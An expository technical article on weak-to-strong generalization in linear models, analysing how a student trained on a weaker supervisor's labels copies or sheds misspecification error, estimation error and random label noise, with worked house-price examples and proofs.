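# Deterministic supervisor errors and independent label noise in linear weak-to-strong models

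## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model (the student) trains on labels from a less capable model (the supervisor) and becomes more accurate than the supervisor. A label is the answer paired with a training example, such as "positive" for a favorable film review, and a weak label is the supervisor's answer, used in place of the true one. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as increasingly common to use trained models to label data for more capable ones.

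Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the name and the basic experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, such as one that writes a million lines of code too complicated for any person to check. This problem lay mostly in the future, and nobody could run the experiment directly, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor.

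### The 2023 experiments

The team fine-tuned (trained further) a small pretrained language model, the supervisor, on true labels for a task and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those weak labels alone. For comparison, they fine-tuned a second copy of the large model on true labels, and its performance served as the ceiling. Their main measure, the performance gap recovered, is the share of the gap between supervisor and ceiling that the student closes. If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the student 70% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

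The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language classification datasets, GPT-4 trained on the labels of a model at roughly GPT-2's level typically recovered about half the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap under the smallest supervisors, but more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. In reward modeling, the task of predicting which of several chatbot answers people prefer, students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Still, students beat their supervisors in virtually every setting. An extra training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but it had little effect or even hurt when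 the two models were close in size.

It is not obvious why the student should outperform its weak supervisor. Training pushes it to reproduce the weak labels, including the wrong ones, and nothing in the procedure marks which ones are wrong. Burns and colleagues reasoned that with unlimited data, plain training on weak labels should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly and recover none of the performance gap. They hoped the student would do better because pretraining had already taught it to represent the task well, so the weak labels would only have to bring out an existing ability.

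Students partly imitated their supervisors and partly corrected them. They often agreed with their supervisors noticeably more than the supervisors agreed with the truth, so they must have learned some of the supervisors' mistakes. Stopping training at the point of best accuracy on true labels, which are unavailable in the situation being modeled, raised the recovered gap on the language tasks by 15 percentage points. This suggests that students keep absorbing errors as training continues. Yet larger students reproduced fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to fit them.

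A student copies some of the supervisor's errors and drops others. Burns and colleagues stressed that errors in weak labels depend on the input rather than being scattered at random, and a first comparison of error types suggested that errors do less damage when they are hard for the student to imitate. *Trust Functions* (2026) builds on that dependence in experiments with the open OLMo2 and Qwen3 models. It trains a small network to estimate from the supervisor's internal activations whether each weak label is correct, then gives the student only the labels with the highest scores. This filter relies on the errors being predictable, so it could not detect errors that occurred purely by chance.

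The argument about unlimited data also assumes that the student can express whatever function the supervisor computes. For linear models, one can say exactly when that is true and what happens when it is not.

### The two-stage linear model

A pretrained model turns an input into a long list of numbers, called features. A linear model keeps these features fixed and trains only the weights it uses to add them up.

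Suppose the inputs are houses and two features matter. Let $u$ be $+1$ for a large house and $-1$ for a small one, and let $v$ be $+1$ near a station and $-1$ far from one, with all four kinds of house equally common. The target function, which both supervisor and student should learn, is the price relative to the local average in units of 10,000 euros, $f = 2u + v$. It equals 3 for a large house near a station, 1 for a large house far from one, $-1$ for a small house near a station and $-3$ for a small house far from one.

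A model whose only feature is $u$ can express only multiples of $u$, such as $2u$ or $-0.5u$. A model's span is the set of functions it can express by weighting its features. Here the target lies outside the span, because no multiple of $u$ separates near houses from far ones.

Least squares chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared gaps between predictions and labels. Suppose the size-only model is trained on two labels, 2.5 for a large house and $-1.5$ for a small one. With weight $c$ it predicts $c$ and $-c$, so the squared gaps add up to $(2.5 - c)^2 + (-1.5 + c)^2$, which is smallest at $c = 2$.

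As the number of clean labels grows, the fit converges to the projection of the target on the span, which is the member of the span closest to the target when distance is the average squared difference over all inputs. A multiple $cu$ differs from the target by $(2 - c)u + v$, which has average square $(2 - c)^2 + 1$, again smallest at $c = 2$. There is no cross term because the product $uv$ takes the values $1, -1, -1, 1$ on the four kinds of house and averages to zero. Two functions whose product averages to zero are orthogonal. We write $\langle a, b\rangle = \mathbb{E}[a(x)b(x)]$ for the average product over inputs and $\|a\|^2 = \langle a, a\rangle$ for the average square, so $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal when $\langle a, b\rangle = 0$. As in Pythagoras' theorem, the target's average square of 5 is the sum of 4 for the projection $2u$ and 1 for the remainder $v$.

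Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, apply the same picture to the student. Given unlimited weak labels, the student becomes the projection of the supervisor onto the set of functions it can express. It therefore imitates the supervisor perfectly if and only if the supervisor's function already belongs to that set.

The full model has two stages, and the version that Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, analyze is typical. In stage one the supervisor sees $n$ inputs with true labels $y_i = f(x_i) + z_i$, where $z_i$ is random noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. It has its own features $\phi_w(x)$ and fits them by least squares:

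$$\theta_w = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\phi_w(x_i)^\top \theta - y_i\right)^2, \qquad g(x) = \phi_w(x)^\top \theta_w .$$

In stage two the student receives $N$ fresh inputs, usually many more than $n$, and fits its different features $\phi_s(x)$ to the supervisor's predictions:

$$\theta_s = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(\phi_s(x_j)^\top \theta - g(x_j)\right)^2, \qquad s(x) = \phi_s(x)^\top \theta_s .$$

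Each model's score is its mean squared error against the target, $\|g - f\|^2$ for the supervisor and $\|s - f\|^2$ for the student. The supervisor error is the function $e(x) = g(x) - f(x)$. The supervisor $g$ depends on the random noise $z_i$ and the random draw of the $n$ inputs in stage one, but it is fixed afterward, so it always gives the same house the same wrong price.

Variants keep the two stages but change the features or how the weights are chosen. Wu and colleagues give both models random features and penalize large weights. In *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the supervisor and student share the same features, and each has the smallest weights that fit its labels exactly.

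If stage one were repeated many times with new label noise, the bias would be the mean squared gap between the average fit and the target, and the variance would be the mean squared distance of the individual fits from their average. When the size-only supervisor learns from four labels, one for each kind of house, with noise of variance 1, its weight is 2 plus the average of four noise terms, so the variance is $1/4$. The bias is 1 because the average fit, $2u$, lacks the station term. The expected error is the sum of the two, 1.25. With 400 labels, 100 for each kind of house, it falls to 1.0025, and more data cannot bring it below 1.

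### Why researchers use linear models here

The simplest reason to study linear models is that people often freeze a large model and fit only a linear layer on top of its features. Charikar and colleagues give this justification, as does *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025). For a frozen model, the linear analysis describes the training exactly, except that it assumes squared error as the loss.

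The other reason is that fine-tuning the whole network is approximately linear if training moves the weights only slightly. The change in the output is then approximately a weighted sum of the output's sensitivities to each weight, measured before training, and these sensitivities serve as the features. Dong and colleagues rely on this approximation to extend their results from linear layers to general fine-tuning.

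*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested the linear approximation of fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, using 16 or 64 training examples per class. To pass, the approximation had to meet several criteria, including achieving at least half the improvement from real fine-tuning. It passed consistently on eight of 14 language tasks and failed consistently on five, including three about whether one sentence follows from or answers another. The thresholds were hand-picked, as the paper acknowledges, and the result covers one small model with very little data.

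Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights can bring fine-tuning closer to the linear regime. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig et al., 2026) tested this on a grammaticality task. A moderate penalty reduced the distance between the fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linear approximation from 1.47 to 1.12, while accuracy stayed at about 79.6%. The gain in linearity was modest, the models were again small, and ordinary fine-tuning does not include this penalty.

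The 2023 experiments provide the most direct evidence of what linear models miss. Averaged over a subset of the language tasks, a linear classifier trained on true labels using the large model's frozen features reached 72% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole model on the same labels reached 82%. When Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the model on weak labels before fitting the linear classifier on true labels, accuracy was 78%. Training on flawed labels had improved the student's features, which cannot happen in a model with fixed features.

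Some theory covers students that learn features. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) analyze a two-layer convolutional network trained on labels from a linear supervisor. They find that, given plenty of data, the student corrects weak labels early in training but can get worse again if training continues. Such results hold for specially structured data, and most of the theory still concerns linear models.

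Li and Cai (2026) point out in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that training a linear student on a mixture of supervisors' labels gives the same mixture of the students that each set of labels would have produced alone. Since the weak labels are the sum $f + e$ of the target and the supervisor error, the student is the sum of one student trained on $f$ and another trained on $e$, so one can follow the error through training separately. This no longer holds if fine-tuning is nonlinear or if the training settings are re-tuned for each new set of labels.

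### Two supervisors with the same accuracy

Burns and colleagues describe supervisor errors as harder to deal with than uniform label noise, whereas Dong and colleagues argue that they can act exactly like independent label noise. In Dong and colleagues' example, the supervisor identifies a car's brand by its body design and the student by its logo, so the supervisor's mistakes about design appear random given only the logo.

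In the house-price example, suppose the student has both features, $u$ and $v$, so it can express the target. One supervisor labels each house with its correct price plus or minus 1, choosing the sign by a new coin flip each time. The other uses only size and always gives the label $2u$.

| House | Target | Coin-flip supervisor | Size-only supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, near station | 3 | 4 or 2 | 2 |
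| Large, far | 1 | 2 or 0 | 2 |
| Small, near station | −1 | 0 or −2 | −2 |
| Small, far | −3 | −2 or −4 | −2 |

Every label from either supervisor is off by exactly 1, so both have a mean squared error of 1. If the student is trained on 200 labels from the coin-flip supervisor, 50 for each kind of house, the random errors largely cancel. The student's expected mean squared error is then 0.01, and it halves each time the number of labels doubles. A student trained on the size-only supervisor's labels learns $2u$ and has a mean squared error of 1, regardless of the number of labels.

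A student does not always copy its supervisor's systematic errors. Suppose a supervisor always prices large houses near a station and small houses far from one too high by 1, and the other two kinds too low by 1. Its labels are 4, 0, −2 and −2, in the order of the table. Least squares on equal numbers of each kind gives the weights 2 and 1, which match the target exactly because the error, $uv$, is orthogonal to both of the student's features. Li and Cai construct a similar pair of cases. The supervisors' average squared error is 5 in both, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other (it can exceed 5 because this student's features also miss part of the target). The cases differ only in whether the large error points in a direction that the student can express.

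## Three sources of supervisor error

More labels compensate for the coin-flip supervisor's errors but not the size-only supervisor's, although both supervisors are equally accurate. Most supervisors fall between these extremes because their errors have several causes.

Suppose the size-only supervisor learned from four noisy labels and ended up with the weight 2.3 instead of 2. It prices every house at $2.3u$, so its error is

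$$e = 2.3u - (2u + v) = 0.3u - v .$$

More labels would shrink $0.3u$, which comes from the noise in the four labels, but no amount of data would remove $-v$, the missing station effect.

In general, let $g^*$ be the projection of the target on the supervisor's span, which is the function the supervisor would learn from unlimited clean data. Its error then splits into two terms:

$$e = \underbrace{(g^* - f)}_{\text{misspecification error}} + \underbrace{(g - g^*)}_{\text{estimation error}} .$$

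The misspecification error is orthogonal to every function in the supervisor's span, and the estimation error lies inside that span, so their mean squares add up, here to $1 + 0.09 = 1.09$. Unlike these two errors, independent label noise is not a function of the input, because it adds a fresh random error to each label.

### What is random in each error

Misspecification error is random only through the choice of input. It depends on the target, the supervisor's features and the input distribution, but not on the supervisor's training sample, so retraining on new data from the same distribution does not change it. In lecture slides on overfitting, Abu-Mostafa calls it deterministic noise and notes that, unlike ordinary noise, it depends on the set of functions the model can express and is fixed for a given input.

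In some analyses, the supervisor errs only because it has too few features. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) gives the supervisor a small number of random features and trains it on the entire population of inputs with true labels. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) also assumes an optimally trained supervisor.

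Estimation error varies with the supervisor's random training sample, through both the noise in its $n$ labels and the draw of its $n$ inputs. The inputs matter even when the labels are perfect. Suppose the size-only supervisor is trained on four correctly priced houses: two large ones near a station, one large one far from a station and one small one far from a station. Its least-squares weight is the average of $u \cdot f$ over these houses, $(3 + 3 + 1 + 3)/4 = 2.5$. Because the sample is unbalanced, the estimated size effect includes some of the station effect, which the supervisor cannot express. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, describe this as a conspiracy between randomly drawn inputs and a target that is not linear in the features, which makes fitted slopes vary from sample to sample even when the labels contain no noise.

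A supervisor's misspecification thus acts as noise in its own training. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as an effective noise variance, which is the label noise variance $\sigma^2$ plus the mean square of the part of the target that the model cannot express. If the label noise has variance 1, the size-only supervisor's effective variance is $1 + 1 = 2$ per label. When it learns from four randomly chosen houses, its weight has variance $2/4 = 0.5$, twice the 0.25 it has with exactly one house of each kind.

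The same sum appears in the formula that Dong and colleagues derive for a supervisor with Gaussian features. Let $d_w$ be the number of independent directions in its features and $\rho_w = \|g^* - f\|^2$ its misspecification error. Regrouped by source, the expected mean squared error is

$$\rho_w + (\sigma^2 + \rho_w)\,\frac{d_w}{n - d_w - 1} .$$

The term with the fraction is the estimation error. With 10 directions, 31 labels, $\sigma^2 = 1$ and $\rho_w = 0.2$, the misspecification error is 0.2 and the estimation error is 0.6. With 1,011 labels, the estimation error falls to 0.012, while the misspecification error stays at 0.2. Dong and colleagues instead compute the variance with the training inputs held fixed, so they count the error that the random draw of inputs adds through $\rho_w$ as bias. They also assume that $\rho_w$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, so their analysis is mainly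 about estimation error, whereas Medvedev and colleagues exclude estimation error altogether.

Independent label noise, such as the coin-flip supervisor's, is drawn separately for each label. It has mean zero and is independent of the input, the target and the errors on all other labels. The noise $z_i$ in the supervisor's own training labels is also of this kind, but it reaches the student only as estimation error in the trained supervisor.

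| Error | Random over | Independent of | On a second label for the same house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecification error | Only the input | The supervisor's training sample | The same |
| Estimation error | The supervisor's training inputs and their label noise | The inputs the student receives | The same, unless the supervisor is retrained |
| Independent label noise | Each single label | The input, the target and all other labels | New |

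### Both kinds of model error reach the student as one function

Because a trained supervisor is a fixed function, its labels alone are not enough to separate misspecification from estimation error. For example, a second supervisor could have both features and learn from one label of each kind, with values 2.3, 2.3, −2.3 and −2.3 in the order used before. The noise in these labels is −0.7, 1.3, −1.3 and 0.7. Least squares gives the weights 2.3 for size and 0 for the station. This supervisor can express the target exactly, so its error is all estimation error, but that error is the same function $0.3u - v$ as before. A student trained on its labels therefore learns the same function as a student of the size-only supervisor.

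Treating the supervisor's estimation error as independent noise on each weak label can therefore greatly understate the student's error. Suppose the size-only supervisor learns from one label for each kind of house, with noise of variance 1, so that its weight has variance 0.25. A student with both features then receives 200 weak labels, 50 for each kind of house. All 200 contain the same mistake in the size weight, so averaging over them does not reduce it, and the student's expected error from this mistake is 0.25. If the 200 labels instead had independent errors of variance 0.25, the student's expected error would be $2 \times 0.25/200 = 0.0025$, a hundred times smaller.

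Dong and colleagues state that supervisor error can act like independent label noise, which holds when the supervisor's features are almost unrelated to the student's. This does not apply here because the two models share the size feature. Li and Cai avoid the issue because they do not assume that $e$ has mean zero or is independent of anything.

### Misspecification error is always correlated with the target

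Misspecification error differs from noise in a way that one can prove in a few lines. If $g$ is the best least-squares fit in the supervisor's span, then

$$\langle e, f \rangle = -\|e\|^2 .$$

In words, the average of error times target equals minus the average squared error.

To see why, multiply the supervisor's predictions by a factor $1 + t$. The result still lies in its span, and its mean squared error is

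$$\|(1+t)g - f\|^2 = \|e\|^2 + 2t\,\langle g, e\rangle + t^2\|g\|^2 .$$

Since $g$ is already the best fit, this must be smallest at $t = 0$, which requires $\langle g, e \rangle = 0$. The error is orthogonal to the supervisor's own predictions. Now write the target as $f = g - e$ and multiply by $e$:

$$\langle e, f \rangle = \langle e, g \rangle - \langle e, e \rangle = 0 - \|e\|^2 .$$

The size-only supervisor with weight 2 has errors of −1, 1, −1 and 1 on the four kinds of house, where the targets are 3, 1, −1 and −3. The products of error and target are −3, 1, 1 and −3, which average −1, and the mean squared error is 1.

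Independent label noise has an average product of zero with the target, so a misspecified supervisor's error cannot be independent noise unless it is zero. The relationship between the error and the target weakens as the supervisor improves. When both average to zero, as in the house example, their correlation is $-\|e\|/\|f\|$. This is about −0.45 for the size-only supervisor, which captures 80% of the target's average square, and −0.1 for a supervisor that captures 99%.

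The minus sign means that the labels vary too little. Economists have studied the same pattern in survey data. In *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error*, Hyslop and Imbens (2001) consider reported values that are optimal predictions of the true ones. The error is then uncorrelated with the report and must be correlated with the truth. Hyslop and Imbens explain in their working paper that this might happen because people who know they are unsure of a figure may report their best estimate of it. When such reports are the outcome in a regression, as weak labels are for the student, the estimated effects are biased toward zero. In the house example, the station's weight drops from 1 to 0.

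Many supervisors do not reach the best fit because training stops early or penalizes large weights. The identity then becomes an inequality. Medvedev and colleagues call a model shrinkage-optimal if scaling its predictions toward zero cannot improve its fit to its training labels. They prove that gradient descent started from zero produces such a model at any stopping time, in the limit of small steps and unlimited data. For such a supervisor $\langle g, e \rangle \le 0$, and the same substitution gives $\langle e, f \rangle \le -\|e\|^2$. For example, if the size-only supervisor stops at weight 1.5, its error is $-0.5u - v$. The error's average product with the target is −2, which is below −1.25, the negative of its mean square.

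The average product of estimation error and the target can be positive or negative. It is $0.6$ for the error $0.3u$, and would have been $-0.6$ if the noise had pushed the weight to 1.7 instead. The identity can therefore fail for a single trained supervisor. With weight 2.3, the average product of the total error and the target is $-0.4$, although the mean squared error is 1.09.

### Splitting an error into its average and a remainder

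Supervisors need not be fixed functions. A human annotator may judge the same answer differently on two days. To cover such cases, write each label as $f(x) + \varepsilon$ and split the error into its average at the given input and whatever is left:

$$\varepsilon = \bar e(x) + \eta, \qquad \bar e(x) = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \mid x] .$$

Here $\bar e(x)$ is the average error over the labels that the supervisor might give to $x$. Abu-Mostafa uses the same split to define a noisy target as a fixed function (the average label at each input) plus noise.

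Only the average $\bar e$ can be copied. At every input the remainder $\eta$ averages to zero, so its average product with any function of the input is zero as well. A student $s$ with unlimited labels minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s(x) - f(x) - \varepsilon)^2\big] = \|s - (f + \bar e)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}[\eta^2] .$$

The cross term is zero, and $\mathbb{E}[\eta^2]$ does not depend on the student. With unlimited labels, training on the noisy labels therefore gives the same student as training on $f + \bar e$. With finitely many labels, $\eta$ still adds random variation to the student's weights, which shrinks as the number of labels grows.

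This argument doesn't require the error to be fully independent of the input. Buja and colleagues distinguish three conditions, from weakest to strongest: an error may be orthogonal to the features in a model, orthogonal to every function of the input, or completely independent of the input. Misspecification error satisfies only the first, and only for the supervisor's own features. The remainder $\eta$ satisfies the second by construction, even if it is larger for some inputs than for others.

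The split depends on what one holds fixed. A student usually learns from one trained supervisor, so the average is over that supervisor's labels, which gives $\bar e = e$ and no remainder. If each label came from a new supervisor trained on fresh data, most of the estimation error would be in the remainder, which is why averaging over several supervisors can help.

Some evidence suggests that language models' errors stay largely fixed across repeated rounds of labeling. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (2025) compared two ways of corrupting the labels in graph datasets, each repeated ten times. Random errors with a rate that depended only on the class were spread evenly over the items in that class, while errors generated with a language model occurred repeatedly on the same items.

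### Deterministic errors that act like noise, and random errors that students copy

It is tempting to conclude that students copy deterministic errors and average out random ones. Three cases show that this is wrong.

Suppose a supervisor prices each house at its correct value plus or minus 1, and a hash of the address determines the sign. A hash function turns a text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. The error is therefore deterministic, and $\bar e$ is the whole error. Over many addresses, though, the two signs are about equally common for each kind of house, so the error is nearly orthogonal to $u$ and $v$. A student with these two features and 200 labels for different addresses, 50 for each kind of house, has an expected error of about 0.01, the same as with the coin-flip supervisor.

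If each supervisor labels the same 200 houses twice, the coin-flip supervisor's second labels contain new errors, and using both sets halves the student's expected error to 0.005. The hash supervisor's second labels are identical to the first and do not help. A student that had the sign of the hash as a feature would learn it with weight 1 and copy the whole error. The student copies only the projection of $\bar e$ on the span of its features, so a nonzero $\bar e$ is necessary for copying but not sufficient.

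Human annotators who score answers sometimes overlook a mistake and give an answer one point too many. Suppose this happens at random, with probability 0.1 for short answers and 0.4 for long ones, and that both lengths are equally common. Individual errors are unpredictable, but the average error $\bar e$ is 0.1 for short answers and 0.4 for long ones. A student that can represent length and a constant therefore learns to score long answers 0.3 points higher than short answers of the same quality. The mean squared error of the labels is $(0.1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.25$. Of this, $(0.1^2 + 0.4^2)/2 = 0.085$, about a third, remains in the student however many labels it receives, while the other 0.165 averages out.

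Such errors are plausible. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators comparing two responses tend to skip the later part, especially of the response they reject. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tested how length affects judgments of legal writing. In 300 comparisons, returning annotators judged pairs again after researchers reversed which text was longer. *JudgmentBench* estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the original above-chance preference for the better text, assuming that being longer helps that text as much as being shorter hurts it. Preferring longer answers need not be an error, because good legal answers often have to be longer.

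A higher error rate on some inputs is not enough for copying, though. If the annotators were as likely to give a point too many as a point too few, $\bar e$ would be zero for both lengths and the student would copy nothing; the errors on long answers would only be noisier. Errors in yes-or-no labels can't cancel this way, because an error can only turn a label into its opposite.

Random flips of such labels are the third case. Suppose the true label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and each label flips with probability $p$, regardless of the input. The average label is

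$$(1-p)\,y + p\,(-y) = (1 - 2p)\,y .$$

If each label $y = \pm 1$ is flipped with probability $p = 0.2$, an input whose true label is 1 has an average label of 0.6. The error is $-2y$ when the label is flipped and 0 otherwise, so its mean is $-2py$ rather than zero. This mean contributes $4p^2 = 0.16$ to the mean squared error of $4p = 0.8$, and the variance contributes the remaining $4p(1-p) = 0.64$. A student that can express $y$ reproduces the mean error, so it predicts 0.6 where it should predict 1.

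The same shrinkage appears when the true label is itself uncertain. If it is $+1$ with probability $q$, the flipped label is $+1$ with probability

$$(1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q) = (1-2p)\,q + p,$$

as in the derivation in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) and the general rule in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015). For $p$ below one half, this moves every probability toward one half without crossing it.

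The copied shrinkage adds 0.16 to the student's squared error at $p = 0.2$, but given enough labels, it doesn't reduce the student's accuracy if only the sign of its prediction matters. *Sparse Robust Classification via the Kernel Mean* (2015) proves a result of this kind for a classifier that averages the training examples weighted by their labels. Random flips multiply that average by $1 - 2p$, which leaves every decision unchanged.

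This protection depends on equal flip rates. Suppose 60% of positive labels flip to negative and no negative labels flip. Positive examples then have an average label of $-0.2$, and a student that predicts by sign calls all of them negative. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) states that a noisy label still carries information about the true one when the two flip rates add up to less than 1, as they do here. The size of the prediction still reflects this information, because negative examples have an average label of $-1$, but its sign does not.

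Research on classification usually sorts label noise by what the probability of an error depends on. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) calls labels noisy completely at random if that probability is the same for every example, at random if it depends only on the true class, and not at random if it also depends on the example's features. X-rays that are mislabeled more often because they are blurry are an example of the last type, which *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) calls instance-dependent. These categories describe when errors occur, but not how much of the error a student copies. Flips completely at random still leave a copied part of $-2py$, while errors that depend on the input through a hash leave almost no copied part.

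An error is deterministic if the input determines it, but whether the student copies it depends on how the average error relates to the functions the student can express. The language-model experiments of Burns and colleagues fit this distinction. They built several sets of labels with the same error rate as a real weak model, including one with the labels of the longest prompts flipped and one with labels flipped at random. With random flips, the student often kept improving throughout training. With the real weak model's errors, it often improved for a while and then began to learn the errors. With the longest prompts flipped, it learned the errors much faster. The real model's errors and the flips on long prompts are both fixed functions of the input, but a rule about length is far easier for the student to express.

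## The part of a fixed error that the student copies

When the student has unlimited weak labels and no penalty on its weights, one can calculate exactly how much of a fixed error it copies, whatever the source of the error.

Let $P$ be the projection onto the student's span, so that $Ph$ is the function in the span closest to $h$. Let $Qh = h - Ph$ be the remainder, which is orthogonal to every function in the span. With unlimited weak labels from the supervisor $g$, the student is $s = Pg$.

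Now put in $g = f + e$. The function $Pf + Pe$ lies in the span, and subtracting it from $g$ leaves $Qf + Qe$, which is orthogonal to the span. Only the projection of $g$ has both properties, so

$$s = Pf + Pe .$$

Here $Pf$ is the student that unlimited true labels would produce, and $Pe$ is the copied part of the supervisor error. Subtracting the target $f = Pf + Qf$ gives the student's own error, $s - f = Pe - Qf$. Because $Pe$ lies in the span and $Qf$ is orthogonal to it, their mean squares add:

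$$\|s - f\|^2 = \|Qf\|^2 + \|Pe\|^2 .$$

The term $\|Qf\|^2$ comes from the part of the target that the student cannot express, and it would remain even with perfect labels. The term $\|Pe\|^2$ is the error added by learning from the supervisor. The rest of the supervisor error, $Qe$, has no effect. Li and Cai prove this projection rule.

The supervisor's own mean squared error is $\|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2$. The student's gain, meaning the supervisor's error minus the student's, is therefore

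$$\|e\|^2 - \|s - f\|^2 = \|Qe\|^2 - \|Qf\|^2 .$$

The student sheds $Qe$ and takes on $Qf$ in exchange.

Suppose a supervisor that predicts house prices has the features $u$, $v$ and $uv$, and that training on too few noisy labels gave it $g = 2.3u + 0.8v + 0.5uv$. The target is still $2u + v$, so the supervisor's error is $0.3u - 0.2v + 0.5uv$, with mean square $0.09 + 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.38$. A student with the features $u$ and $v$ learns $2.3u + 0.8v$. It copies the $0.3u - 0.2v$ part of the error and drops $0.5uv$, so its mean squared error is 0.13. With a finite number of weak labels, the $0.5uv$ term would also slightly change the student's weights, by an amount that shrinks as labels are added.

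### When the student copies everything

If the supervisor's function lies in the student's span, then $Pg = g$ and the student can copy the supervisor exactly from a finite number of labels. Some weights $\theta_0$ give $\phi_s(x)^\top\theta_0 = g(x)$ on every input, so they fit all $N$ weak labels with zero error. If the $N$ feature vectors have full rank, which requires at least as many labels as the student has features, no other weights fit equally well. Least squares then returns $\theta_0$, and the student agrees with the supervisor on all inputs, including those outside the training set.

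Take the size-only supervisor $g = 2.3u$ and a student that predicts $au + bv$. Two labels are enough. A large house near a station gives $a + b = 2.3$, and a large house far from one gives $a - b = 2.3$, so $a = 2.3$ and $b = 0$. The student has the station feature that its supervisor lacks, and the target requires it, but the labels set its weight to zero. A thousand more labels would give the same two equations and their mirror images. (The full-rank condition does matter. A large house near a station and a small one far away both give $a + b = 2.3$, which leaves the split between the two weights open.)

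So a student that has all of its supervisor's features and some more ends up with exactly the same error as the supervisor.

This can happen even if the two models share no features. Suppose the student's features are $u + v$ and $u - v$. Neither is the size feature $u$, but their sum is $2u$, so size is in the student's span. With a weight of 1.15 on each, the student predicts $2.3u$ and copies the supervisor as before.

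*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves exact copying in two such settings. In the first, both models use the same $p$ features and the inputs are Gaussian. If the student has at least $p$ weak labels, its weights equal the supervisor's with probability one. In the second, each feature is a random linear combination of $p$ input coordinates, and the two models draw their features independently. The student reproduces the supervisor if it has more than $p$ features and more than $p$ labels.

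For example, when the input has 100 coordinates, a student with 200 features and 150 labels exactly copies a supervisor with 20 features. The student's features are random combinations of these coordinates and span every linear function of the input, including the supervisor's. The student has more features than labels, but only 100 of its features are linearly independent, so 150 labels determine its predictions.

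Oliveira and Paquette find the same limit for an infinitely wide random-feature student. Its error converges to the supervisor's if training continues indefinitely, so any improvement depends on stopping early.

Extra capacity therefore cannot by itself explain why students beat their supervisors. In a linear model, a student can beat its supervisor only if the supervisor's function lies partly outside the student's span, or if something such as early stopping or too few labels keeps the student from fitting the weak labels fully.

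### The gain equals the misfit when the student can express the target

The misfit is the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the supervisor's. Charikar and colleagues use it to quantify how much a student improves. Their theorem concerns a student that chooses, from a convex set of functions, the one closest to the supervisor. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two of its members. If the target also belongs to the set, then

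$$\|s - f\|^2 \le \|g - f\|^2 - \|s - g\|^2 ,$$

so the student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit. The supervisor may be any function at all.

The proof starts from the student $s$ and moves a small fraction $t$ of the way toward the target. Convexity keeps the new function in the set, so it cannot be closer to $g$ than $s$ is. Its squared distance from $g$ is

$$\|s + t(f - s) - g\|^2 = \|s - g\|^2 + 2t\,\langle f - s,\, s - g\rangle + t^2\|f - s\|^2 .$$

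For small positive $t$ this can only stay at or above $\|s - g\|^2$ if $\langle f - s, s - g\rangle \ge 0$. Expanding the supervisor's error around the student then gives

$$\|f - g\|^2 = \|f - s\|^2 + \|s - g\|^2 + 2\,\langle f - s,\, s - g\rangle ,$$

and dropping the last term, which is not negative, yields the theorem.

A linear model's span is a special convex set because one can also move away from the target, with negative $t$, and stay inside it. The product $\langle f - s, s - g\rangle$ must then be zero, and the inequality becomes an equality. The target, the student and the supervisor form a right triangle with the right angle at the student, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

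$$\underbrace{\|g - f\|^2}_{\text{supervisor's error}} = \underbrace{\|s - f\|^2}_{\text{student's error}} + \underbrace{\|s - g\|^2}_{\text{misfit}} .$$

The projection rule gives the same result. When the target is in the span, $Qf = 0$, so the gain and the misfit $\|Qg\|^2$ both equal $\|Qe\|^2$. In the example with three features, the misfit is the mean square of $0.5uv$, or 0.25, which equals the gain of $0.38 - 0.13$.

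For convex sets that are not linear, the gain can exceed the misfit. Suppose the supervisor predicts $2.3u + v$, and the student has both features but a rule caps its size weight at 2.1. The student learns $2.1u + v$. Its error is 0.01 and the supervisor's is 0.09, so the gain is 0.08, while the misfit is 0.04.

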